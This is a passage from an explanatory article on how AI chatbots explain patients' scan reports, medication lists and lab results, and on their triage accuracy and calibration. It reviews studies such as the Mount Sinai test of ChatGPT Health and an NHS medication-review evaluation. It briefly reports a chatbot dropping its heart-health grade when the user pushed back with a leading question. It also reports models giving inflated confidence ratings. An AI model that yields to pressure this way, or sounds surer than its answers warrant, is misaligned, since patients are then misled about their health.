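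The error rate depends heavily on the kind of report. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* (Anand, Ghersin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o summarized 250 consecutive reports on fistulas, abnormal tunnels between the bowel and the skin near the anus. Clinicians found discrepancies in 15.2% of the summaries and hallucinations in 11.6%. Most hallucinations were errors in position, which the prompt had asked GPT-4o to describe using a clock face. Some summaries mentioned active Crohn's disease in patients whose fistulas had another cause, and others left out unrelated findings such as hernias.

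The clinicians judged that 2.4% of the summaries could cause mild harm and none could cause anything worse. They reasoned that a clinician would check the summary before making any decision about care. That assumption is fair in a hospital, but not for a patient who pastes a report into a chatbot at home.

Even expert reviewers can overlook a softened finding. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 rewrote 100 real reports. All three orthopedic surgeons rated 91% of the rewrites at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy, and 86% for completeness. In the rewrites that scored lower, the researchers found omitted findings or understated severity. One surgeon, who may simply have been stricter, gave 32 of the 39 low scores. No two surgeons marked down the same text on the same measure, so a softened report could pass two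 of the three specialists.

This helps explain the gap between these studies and the Stanford study. A reviewer who rates a whole text for accuracy can give it a good score even if the word "mild" is missing, whereas GPT-5 had a list of the exact words that had changed.

ChatGPT can also shift the emphasis of a report without getting a fact wrong. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, radiologists judged in 100 of 120 ratings that a summary represented the original findings extremely or very well. But one of the researchers, the neuroradiologist Justin Honce, said ChatGPT sometimes over- or underemphasized findings, according to KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You*.

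Plain words can also mislead. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 rewrote 60 cancer patients' CT reports at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital. One rewrite described bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs as "lung cancer spots", and a radiologist pointed out that the patient might think they had lung cancer. Another used "tumour" for a liver hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. The word is technically defensible, but a cancer patient could take it to mean a second cancer.

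Pathology reports, which describe what a specialist saw in a tissue sample, depend just as much on qualifiers. A prostate biopsy that is "suspicious for" cancer usually leads to more tests, while one that shows cancer leads to a discussion of treatment. In *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, surgeons considered 77% of the rewritten biopsy reports and 95% of the rewritten surgery reports patient-friendly. But a standard measure of reading level barely changed for the biopsy reports and rose slightly for the surgery reports, probably because the technical content is hard to simplify.

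Language models also omit details when they rewrite hospital discharge summaries. In 2024, Jonah Zaretsky and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 50 summaries, which lowered the reading level from 11th grade to 6th, according to Young in *Artificial Intelligence Can Help Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*. Scimex reports in *Could AI be used to make discharge summaries easier for patients* that some of the rewritten summaries left out potentially important details or contained inaccurate information.

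### How much more patients understand

In the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, patients and other laypeople rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.2 out of 5 and of the simplified ones at 4.0. These ratings don't show whether they understood the reports correctly, since people can misread a text without realizing it.

The gain was much smaller when researchers tested comprehension with a quiz. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 people to read either a brain scan report or a version that ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking had simplified. The average score was 5.78 out of 7 with the simplified version and 5.61 with the original. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra correct answer for every six readers. Anxiety was practically the same in both groups.

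The trial probably understates the benefit for many patients. More than 80% of the participants had a university degree, and those who read the original report got 80% of the answers right, which left little room to improve. They were also reading a stranger's report online for 25 cents. A patient with less education and a more difficult report might gain much more. In a Munich trial described in The ASCO Post, simplified CT reports reduced the reading burden for cancer patients, but the model also introduced clinically relevant errors.

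Readers don't always feel they understand a report rewritten in plain language. Erdem and colleagues gave each of 100 volunteers one of the simplified shoulder reports. Although 80% considered the text suitable for patients and 75% said they understood what to do next, only 47% said they understood the terms in it. The prompt had asked GPT-5 for general treatment advice, which the original reports usually lacked, so many readers may have felt surer about what to do than about what was wrong with the shoulder.

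### Is lost detail the price of being understood?

Rewriting a report in plain language unavoidably loses some detail, but there are strong reasons to accept this. A patient who gives up on the original report doesn't learn that the thickening is mild either. One of the Royal Marsden radiologists thought even a short summary was too detailed, and said that as a patient they would mainly want to know whether the disease was better or worse.

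Patients can also prefer very short versions. Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, had GPT-4 cut ten breast scan reports to 50 words each. Patients compared these with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the short versions in 63% of 2,965 comparisons. The preference was almost as strong for the reports that pointed most clearly to cancer. Twenty physicians judged the short versions better for patients in 81% of their ratings but potentially misleading in 10.5%. They found no short version that named the wrong breast or gave the wrong category of suspicion.

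But patients don't necessarily want less detail. At the Royal Marsden, GPT-4 rewrote each report in plain language, once as a short summary and once at full length. Three patient representatives compared the two versions of 20 reports and clearly preferred the full-length ones. The two studies suggest that patients care more about removing jargon than about shortening the text. This is tentative, because three people experienced in cancer research can't represent most patients, and they saw only reports whose rewrites the radiologists had already rated as accurate.

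The radiologists also noted missing information more often in the summaries (six times) than in the full-length versions (three times). They noted factual errors about equally often, 13 times in the summaries and 15 times in the full-length versions.

Qualifiers are also cheap to keep. Many studies measure simplicity with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

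grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

"Your gallbladder wall is mildly thickened, and there is no sign of inflammation" has 13 words and 20 syllables:

- 0.39 × 13 = 5.1
- 11.8 × (20 ÷ 13) = 18.2
- 5.1 + 18.2 − 15.6 ≈ 7.6

"Your gallbladder wall is thickened" has 5 words and 8 syllables, which gives a grade of 5.2. A developer who judged summaries only by this formula would choose it over the sentence that keeps both qualifiers. Alabed and colleagues warn that such scores are easy to manipulate and don't necessarily measure comprehension. In their analysis, simplifying CT reports lowered the average grade from 13.4 to 7.3, so the sentence with both qualifiers is already close to the typical level for a simplified report.

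Lack of space also doesn't seem to explain why the models drop qualifiers such as "mild". Alabed and colleagues found that simplified reports were often longer than the originals, because the models add definitions, explanations and comparisons.

Some omissions matter more than others. Many patients don't need the exact name of a liver segment, and "slightly enlarged" may be more useful to them than a measurement in millimeters. Some of the anatomy terms missing from the Stanford summaries may have been reasonable to omit for this reason. Omitting "suspicious", "severe" or "left" is much harder to justify, because these words are already plain English and can change what the patient should do.

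A chatbot can also supply detail in stages. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, trained a small model to explain discharge notes in conversation, and rewarded it when a simulated patient did well on a quiz about the note. They also tested it on people, who talked with the chatbot or a human for 15 minutes and then took a quiz. The chatbot taught them better than people without medical expertise did. Patients can ask the chatbot how severe a finding is, but many won't think to, because a sentence like "Your gallbladder wall is thickened" sounds complete.

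## Explaining medication lists

A medication list records what clinicians have prescribed or noted down, which can differ a good deal from what the patient takes. This can make the list harder to explain than it looks, even though its entries, which each name a drug, a dose and how often to take it, seem simpler than a scan report.

### Why the list and the pill box differ

Stopped drugs stay on the list until someone removes them, as old diagnoses do. Products that patients buy themselves appear only if a clinician asked about them and entered them. In the Google study by Sayres and colleagues, an 88-year-old woman's list included glucosamine, vitamin B12 and a multivitamin, while a 26-year-old man's contained only vitamin D. He may take nothing else, or perhaps nobody asked. The question paired with his record was about vitamin D interactions, so the answer depended on whether his list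 was complete.

The same drug can also appear under two names, because most drugs have a generic name and at least one brand name. In the study, a 55-year-old man's list gave both names for most of his drugs, such as "Atorvastatin (Lipitor)", but gave only the brand name, Wellbutrin, for one. If another clinic had listed that drug under its generic name, bupropion, a model reading both records might count it as two drugs.

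The table shows what can follow for an invented patient.

| On the list | What the patient does | What a model may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin 5 mg daily | Stopped it two years ago | "Avoid aspirin, because you take warfarin" |
| Lasix 40 mg daily; furosemide 40 mg daily | Takes one tablet a day (they are the same drug) | "You take 80 mg a day" |
| Nothing for heartburn | Buys omeprazole and takes it every day | "None of your medications would lower your magnesium" |
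| Ibuprofen 800 mg twice daily as needed | Takes one about once a month | "You take 1,600 mg of ibuprofen a day" |

AI can put errors into the record too. Some clinicians use AI scribes, programs that draft a note from the conversation with the patient. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes getting drug names wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a related problem in 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians during visits. Physicians found that the model hallucinated in 3.4% of 1,469 encounters, most often by misreading an acronym or a drug name. It made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. A chatbot that later explained such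 a note could repeat the error.

Clinicians correct a medication list by comparing it with what the patient takes, a process called medication reconciliation. Seugling (2026) reports in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* that Medicare now allows AI to do this in annual wellness visits if a clinician reviews the result. Patients can do much of it at home by checking the list against their medicine bottles.

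### What a drug is for

Models can identify what common drugs treat, but many drugs have several uses, and a list often omits the reason for the prescription. Doctors prescribe bupropion for depression and also to help people stop smoking. The 55-year-old man had bipolar disorder and nicotine dependence and used a nicotine patch, so his list alone doesn't show why he took bupropion. If a chatbot told him it was for quitting smoking, he might stop taking it once he had quit, although his doctor had prescribed it for his mood.

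Some patients first need to find out what a pill is. In DHInsights' *One pill, three chatbots, four answers* (2026), a journalist describes expecting brown, oblong tablets of the antidepressant citalopram and finding round white ones in the bottle. ChatGPT identified them from a photo as ibuprofen 800 mg and gave the same answer when she challenged it. Claude suggested a heart drug, then a lower strength of ibuprofen after a second photo. When she typed in the pill's imprint, Google's AI summary correctly identified it as citalopram 40 mg.

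The chatbots all advised her to ask a pharmacist, who settled the question by showing her the stock bottle. She missed only one dose. One person's experience can't establish an error rate, but it shows a task for which a database lookup is better than a model's memory.

### The total daily dose

In one answer in the Google study, Gemini retrieved the dose of a drug and the number of times a day the patient took it, both correctly, and then multiplied them to get a total that was too high. An invented prescription shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the entry for the diabetes drug metformin reads "500 mg tablets, take 2 tablets (1,000 mg) twice daily". The correct calculation is:

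- 2 tablets × 500 mg = 1,000 mg per dose
- 2 doses × 1,000 mg = 2,000 mg a day

If the model takes 1,000 mg as the strength of one tablet, it counts the two tablets twice:

- 2 tablets × 1,000 mg × 2 doses = 4,000 mg a day

The usual maximum for this kind of metformin is 2,550 mg a day, so a patient who believed the second total might halve a correct dose. Searching the record wouldn't expose the mistake, because the record contains every number used in the calculation but probably not the correct total. The patient would have to count the tablets and multiply.

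A correct calculation can also give a dangerously low total if the list is incomplete. Suppose a patient has a prescription painkiller that contains 325 mg of acetaminophen per tablet, with a limit of eight tablets a day. The patient also takes Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen, from the supermarket, as two 500 mg tablets three times a day:

- From the prescription: 8 × 325 mg = 2,600 mg
- From the Tylenol: 6 × 500 mg = 3,000 mg
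- Total: 5,600 mg

Too much acetaminophen can destroy the liver, and the usual limit for a healthy adult is 4,000 mg a day. A model that uses only the medication list will calculate 2,600 mg a day and may reassure the patient. To catch the danger, it has to prompt the patient to list anything else they take for pain.

Doximity, which sells AI tools to clinicians, announced in October that popular general-purpose models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). The company was promoting its own dose-checking tool, which performed best in its research, so this is weak evidence until independent researchers repeat the test.

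### Interactions and unsafe combinations

Patients who ask whether their medications are safe together are usually asking about interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a review, describes language models that did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. A chatbot that searches the web can look up a new guideline, but only if it detects that it needs to. *AI needs patient-level data to be 'clinically useful'* (Paola, 2026) reports on another review, which found that AI for detecting interactions is still at an "early stage" of readiness for practice and needs data about individual patients.

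A drug can also be unsafe because of the patient's history, even if it doesn't interact with anything else on the list. In the bronchitis answer described earlier, Gemini treated the patient's past blood clots and combined contraceptive pill as reasons to see a doctor, but didn't question the pill itself. Seeing a doctor was good advice, since a clot in the lung can cause a cough and breathlessness that resemble bronchitis, but the pill would still be dangerous for the patient after the cough had gone.

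The question was about a cough, and Gemini probably used the record only to answer it. A careful answer would also have asked whether she still took the pill and, if she did, told her to contact the prescriber promptly about another method. The patient could hardly have noticed the omission, because both facts were there and the advice made sense.

Clinicians also criticized Gemini's answer to a question about how to get rid of discoid eczema, an itchy rash in coin-shaped patches. The answer proposed a steroid without addressing the risk that using one on a fungal infection could be mildly harmful.

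### Whether a drug explains a lab result

Before attributing the earlier potassium result of 5.4 to a drug, a model needs to know when the patient started the drug and what else could have raised the result. Lisinopril can raise potassium, but it explains this result only if the patient was taking it before the blood test. If potassium was already 5.3 in March and the patient started lisinopril in May, something else caused at least the first result. The sample may have been hemolyzed. The patient may also be using ibuprofen or a potassium chloride salt substitute, which can raise potassium but are unlikely to be on the medication list.

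Specialists can find these judgments difficult as well. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* tests whether models can identify the drug most likely to have caused an adverse event, using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration that name between 2 and 11 drugs. Three experts supplied the reference answers, but according to the study, even these are not an absolute truth. An explanation should therefore generally be no more definite than "Your lisinopril may be contributing." A patient who reads "your lisinopril is causing this" may stop taking a drug that controls their blood pressure.

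A model that has no medication list can also miss a side effect. One question in the Google study was about sleeping better with insomnia. Without the patient's record, Gemini didn't mention possibly stopping any medications, a possibility the clinicians thought was probably relevant.

### A test on NHS records

The most detailed evidence on real medication lists comes from England. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025, since published in *npj Digital Medicine*), Normand, Borsi and colleagues had a model look for prescribing problems and propose remedies. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025. It had no access to drug databases or guidelines.

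Normand and colleagues selected 300 patients from a database of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, deliberately including many with complicated histories or known prescribing risks. They kept 277 after removing faulty records. One clinician with expertise in medication safety judged the model's findings and remedies for every patient.

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients, and the model had flagged all 206. Of the 71 patients without one, it wrongly flagged 12. It did much worse at working out what the problem was and what to do:

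| Among the 206 patients with a problem | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model saw that something was wrong | 206 | 100% |
| It also identified every problem correctly | 121 | 59% |
| It also proposed the right remedy | 71 | 34% |

The paper's headline result is that the model was fully right for 46.9% of patients, including the 59 for whom it correctly found nothing to do. Among patients who had a problem, it was fully right for about one in three.

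Even the perfect detection score is probably too high. The clinician could see the model's answer while judging each case, and so may have overlooked problems the model missed. The model was also inconsistent. When Normand and colleagues ran it ten times on each patient, its answer matched the original 96% of the time for patients it had originally flagged, but only 63% of the time for those it had originally cleared. Someone with nothing wrong who asks twice could well get a false alarm.

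### Right about the drug, wrong about the patient

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill at once because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, which might have ended |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months before |
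| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Took two strengths of ramipril for a duplicate |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Implied that Monomil XL, a drug for angina, was an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. Most of the others came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, which more medical knowledge wouldn't fix. The ramipril patient had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg because her dose was 3.75 mg, and no single tablet contains that amount. The model advised stopping the smaller one, although it had been told in its instructions that doctors often combine prescriptions this way. It also sometimes treated a prescription as proof that the patient was taking the drug when other entries indicated otherwise.

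The model's instructions may have caused some of its overconfidence. They required specific actions, ruled out vague advice, and included an example answer that began "Stop verapamil immediately". In the failure that the reviewers rated most dangerous, the model gave the same advice for a 76-year-old woman with heart failure. Verapamil can be dangerous in heart failure, but she was probably taking it to control a fast, irregular heartbeat. A doctor needed to find out why she was taking it and consider a safer replacement before stopping it.

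If someone had followed the advice without further checks, 48% of the failures would have caused no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. Only the verapamil case was rated potentially severe.

### What carries over to patients

These reviews were intended for clinicians, who would recognize a split dose of ramipril and know that amitriptyline needs tapering, while a patient may do neither. The harm ratings assumed that nobody checked the advice, so in that respect they apply better to a patient at home than to a clinic.

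Of these findings, mistaken advice to stop or reduce a drug should worry patients most, because they can act on it without a doctor. A patient wrongly advised to start a new prescription drug would still have to persuade a doctor to prescribe it. In another case, the model advised a severely obese woman to stop her contraceptive pill before discussing alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime.

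The study's failure rates don't transfer directly to patients using consumer chatbots. Patients usually ask about one drug, not for a full review, and a consumer chatbot is more likely to suggest talking to a doctor than a model told to be decisive. Newer models should also have more information about drugs like Monomil XL. But the records in the study contained only coded entries, with no doctors' notes, and even a better model has no access to reasons that nobody recorded. Performance also fell as lists grew, from an average score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for patients on up to four medications to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

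Good evidence on patients' own medication questions is still scarce. The closest comes from the questions that patients phoned in to their care teams in the Google study, but Sayres and colleagues break down error rates by the source of the question, not by whether it was about a drug. Patients know which tablets they took this morning, and a chatbot can ask them. The clinician who judged the NHS reviews had only the same coded record as the model.

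## How confident and how urgent the answer sounds

An explanation can sound sure or unsure, and make a result seem trivial or grave, whether or not the explanation is right. The table shows this for the earlier potassium result of 5.4 from a hemolyzed sample.

| Explanation | Right? | How sure it sounds | How serious the result seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sample was damaged, so this may not be your real level. Ask about a repeat test." | Yes | Unsure | Minor |
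| "Your potassium is fine." | Unsupported | Sure | Not serious |
| "This could possibly be the start of kidney failure." | Misleading | Unsure | Very serious |
| "Your potassium is dangerously high." | No | Sure | Very serious |

Hedging doesn't always reassure a reader. The words "could possibly" make the third explanation less certain but hardly less frightening. An explanation can also sound more certain than the original report if the model drops a word such as "suspicious".

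### Calibration

**Calibration** is the match between how sure an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. It is easiest to measure when a model gives each answer a confidence score. Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions and gives half its answers a score of 90% and the rest a score of 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if well calibrated | Right, if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
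| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The overconfident chatbot's ratings are too high by 20 points in one group and 10 in the other, an average of 15. They still help a little, because the chatbot is right more often when its rating is higher. A chatbot that gave every answer a 60% confidence rating and got 60% right would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't help a patient decide which answers to doubt, because they wouldn't be any lower for the wrong ones.

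In a study of questions about radiology reports, the models' confidence ratings were almost useless for detecting errors. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, took 200 reports from a Boston hospital and had a model write ten patient-style questions about each. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 then answered every question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The first two models date from 2024 and Grok 4 from mid-2025, so the results describe older models.

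An AI model scored the 12,000 answers and rated 98% of those about terminology as accurate, compared with 82% of those in an interpretive category called "diagnostic confidence". Most of that gap came from GPT-4o mini, which scored 62% in that category, while the other two models scored about 92%.

| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers: share not fully accurate | 16.1% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
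| Answers rated 8 or higher: share not fully accurate | 16.1% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Serious errors rated 8 or higher | 106 of 113 | 16 of 26 | 7 of 7 |

Answers with a high rating were about as likely to contain an error as answers overall, because the models rated nearly every answer 8 or higher. Grok gave 69% of its answers a 10. The paper also found that 88% of serious errors came with a rating of at least 8, largely because high ratings were so common.

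The number of serious errors is doubtful. The counts in the last row add up to 146, but the paper's abstract gives 131, and its breakdown by question type lists 16 for Claude instead of 26. The judge was also too strict. Four radiologists reviewed a sample of 1,200 answers, including 17 that the judge had rated seriously wrong. They agreed with the judge on only 3 of those 17 and considered 11 of the others fully accurate.

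Newer models also tend to report high confidence in their answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 112 written psychiatric cases to models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each case, the models chose one of four levels of urgency and rated their confidence. They rated their confidence "high" for 96% of answers, including all 23 that missed an emergency, but chose the expected level only 53% of the time. Some of the mismatches were matters of judgment, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

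The researchers in both studies asked for the ratings, which patients rarely see. Neither team measured how confident the wording of the answers sounded to readers.

### One heart, graded from F to B

Asking the same question again can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. In the January 2026 test described earlier, ChatGPT gave Geoffrey Fowler's heart health an F based on a decade of Apple Watch data, then a D once he had added his medical records. When he repeated the question, the grade rose to a C, and on further attempts it moved between F and B, according to his account in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

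Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. He said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove ChatGPT wrong. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless".

Much of the low grade came from the watch's reading of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask. A watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates are 13% too low on average. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he got a new watch, which suggests the change was in the device, but ChatGPT treated the jumps as information about his health. In some conversations it lost track of his age and sex or left out recent blood tests.

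OpenAI could not reproduce the swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that the company was working to make answers more stable before the wider release. Claude first gave Fowler a C, then grades between C and B− on later attempts. Anthropic said chatbots' answers inherently vary. Both companies said their products were not meant for clinical assessments. Fowler replied that the chatbots could then have declined to grade him.

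His heart did not change between questions, so at most one of the grades could be right. The same reasoning limits how accurate a chatbot can be on any question with one correct answer. If its most common answer appears in 6 of 10 attempts, it can't have been right in more than 6 of them, however sure each answer sounded.

The repeat has to be in a new conversation, because in the old one the model's input includes its first answer. Challenging an answer is a different test. When Fowler asked whether he really deserved failing grades, ChatGPT backed down and called them a blunt readout from device data. A leading question like this can also make a model abandon a correct answer.

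Matching answers to a repeated question are weaker evidence. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) used three chatbots' public websites to ask each chatbot 150 questions about breathing and lung problems in early July and again about ten days later. Physicians judged whether a patient would do the same thing after reading either answer.

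| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers lead to the same action | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| Answers contradict each other | 1 question | 3 questions | 5 questions |
| First answer clinically acceptable | 88% | 81% | 74% |

ChatGPT's first answer was unacceptable for 18 questions, but its second answer differed meaningfully from the first for only nine questions. So for at least nine of the 18, a patient who asked again would have received much the same advice. The chatbots had no personal data, which may be why their answers were more consistent than in Fowler's test.

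### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires, and over-triage is advising more. The best-known test of ChatGPT's triage comes from the Mount Sinai hospital system and is reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the trial version of ChatGPT Health on January 9–11, days after its launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini.

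The researchers wrote two versions of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They then varied each of these 60 scenarios in 16 ways, by changing the patient's race and sex and by including or leaving out a remark from a friend and an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians had used published guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each scenario.

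Half the scenarios had a single right answer:

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

In the other half, the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels, and ChatGPT fell below both in only 3 of 480 responses.

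The 52% under-triage rate that made headlines comes from 64 responses about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. ChatGPT under-triaged 33 of the 64, made up of 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses, each time advising care within 24 to 48 hours.

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man or woman who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood. ChatGPT correctly described this as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then gave reasons not to worry, such as that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". These reasons made the situation seem less serious than the physicians thought it was.

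ChatGPT did much better when the danger was obvious. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a further 128 tests on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery, and it recommended the emergency room every time. Adding these to the original emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, said ChatGPT had trouble with cases that had an "element of time" (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

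### What shifted the advice

In the scenarios with two acceptable levels of urgency, a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" made ChatGPT more likely to change its usual answer, which it did in 13% of responses with a remark and 3% of those without. Of the 40 changes, 21 were toward less urgent care, so the remarks did not consistently lower the urgency of its advice. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the acceptable range. In scenarios with one right answer, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage. Race, sex and obstacles to care made no significant difference either, although the study was too small to rule out effects that would matter to patients.

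Adding test results and vital signs had a much larger effect. It cut over-triage from 95% to 34% among patients who could safely stay at home. For a sore throat with a slight fever, ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in none once it had a negative strep test and a normal white cell count.

In the ketoacidosis case, adding lab results may have made ChatGPT's advice less urgent than it should have been. It recommended the emergency room for all 16 patients when given only their symptoms, but for 11 of 16 when also given lab values that met the definition of ketoacidosis. Some of its explanations called the normal potassium and creatinine "reassuring". The difference is five responses from a single case, so it may not hold for others.

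Normal lab results also changed whether ChatGPT displayed a banner with a crisis line to patients who described suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal ones. For another, it appeared more often with the results than without them. Across seven such cases, each tested with and without results, the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 scenarios. Normal blood tests can't rule out a suicidal crisis, so they shouldn't affect the banner.

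These scenarios test ChatGPT's advice about urgency, not how well it reads a connected record. The prompt, printed in the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, described lab results as "just posted to my patient portal", but the researchers had typed them in, with units and reference ranges. ChatGPT did not have to find the results in a long history or notice that an entry was out of date.

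### Objections to the 52%

According to Pulse Today, a publication for British family doctors, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company also said it continually updates the model.

Reviewers had raised similar points in the journal's published reviews of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper. The study's prompt required a single letter from A to D and told ChatGPT to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. One reviewer wrote that real patients would not write prompts like the study's and that ChatGPT might hedge more if it could answer freely. The same reviewer noted that the 16 variations hardly changed the results, so the 960 tests were not really separate. Another reviewer doubted that people would consult a chatbot in an emergency instead of calling 911.

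Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real patients give messier information, so performance in everyday use was unlikely to be better. That is plausible for a single message, but a patient can also answer questions, which the test did not allow.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest retest in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic version of all 60 scenarios to six later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. With the original prompt, the models chose an acceptable level 82% of the time, barely better than ChatGPT Health's 80% on the same scenarios.

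For the four emergency scenarios, the result depended heavily on how the models had to answer:

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Explanation plus a letter | 17% |
| Original wording, without the answer rules | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

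The later models did better with the original prompt, but letting them answer freely raised the under-triage rate. Much of the increase is explained by the scale, which has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "go to the emergency room now". In free text, the models typically told the patient to be seen today, or to go to the emergency room if a blood sugar or ketone test was high. The two models that judged the answers scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as under-triage.

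A patient who follows that advice will usually get help in time. "Within 24–48 hours" is riskier, because someone having an asthma attack may think they can wait until tomorrow. But ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent letter itself, so the free-text result doesn't excuse that error.

Doctors also disagreed about the asthma case. A physician who checked a small sample of the retest's answers did not think it clearly required the emergency room, while Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay such cases. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the 52% figure depends largely on whether that case required the emergency room.

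The respiratory study by Xiao and colleagues avoids some of these problems. The chatbots answered freely on their public websites, physicians scored the answers, and the scale had a separate level for same-day care. Of the 50 emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The physicians called the under-triage severe in one, three and five cases respectively, so most of these answers were probably only one level too low. The Mount Sinai prompt therefore isn't the only cause of missed emergencies, but 50 cases are too few to give a precise rate, and the chatbots had no chance to ask questions.

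### False alarm and false reassurance

An answer that understates how serious a condition is can delay treatment, while one that overstates it can lead to a sleepless night, a day in an emergency room or unnecessary tests.

The radiology study by Shin and colleagues contains an example of each. GPT-4o mini told a patient that "no serious fractures" were detected, although the report described four broken ribs and a dislocated hip. Two of the three radiologists who first reviewed this answer rated it fully accurate. In the other example, Grok correctly told a patient that the report did not confirm a rib fracture. When it was also given the patient's age, 87, it described how such a fracture heals and what follow-up to expect.

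In the psychiatric study, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that 763 of the models' 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The models under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, each time advising care within 24 to 48 hours. But when a patient needed an appointment within a week, the models recommended that only 20% of the time.

False alarms can outnumber missed emergencies even when a chatbot is equally prone to both, because most questions aren't about emergencies. In the respiratory study, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of emergencies (4 of 50) and over-triaged 8% of the other questions (8 of 100). Suppose 1,000 people ask it about their breathing and 20 of them have an emergency:

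- Missed emergencies: 20 × 8% ≈ 2
- Answers that are too urgent: 980 × 8% ≈ 78

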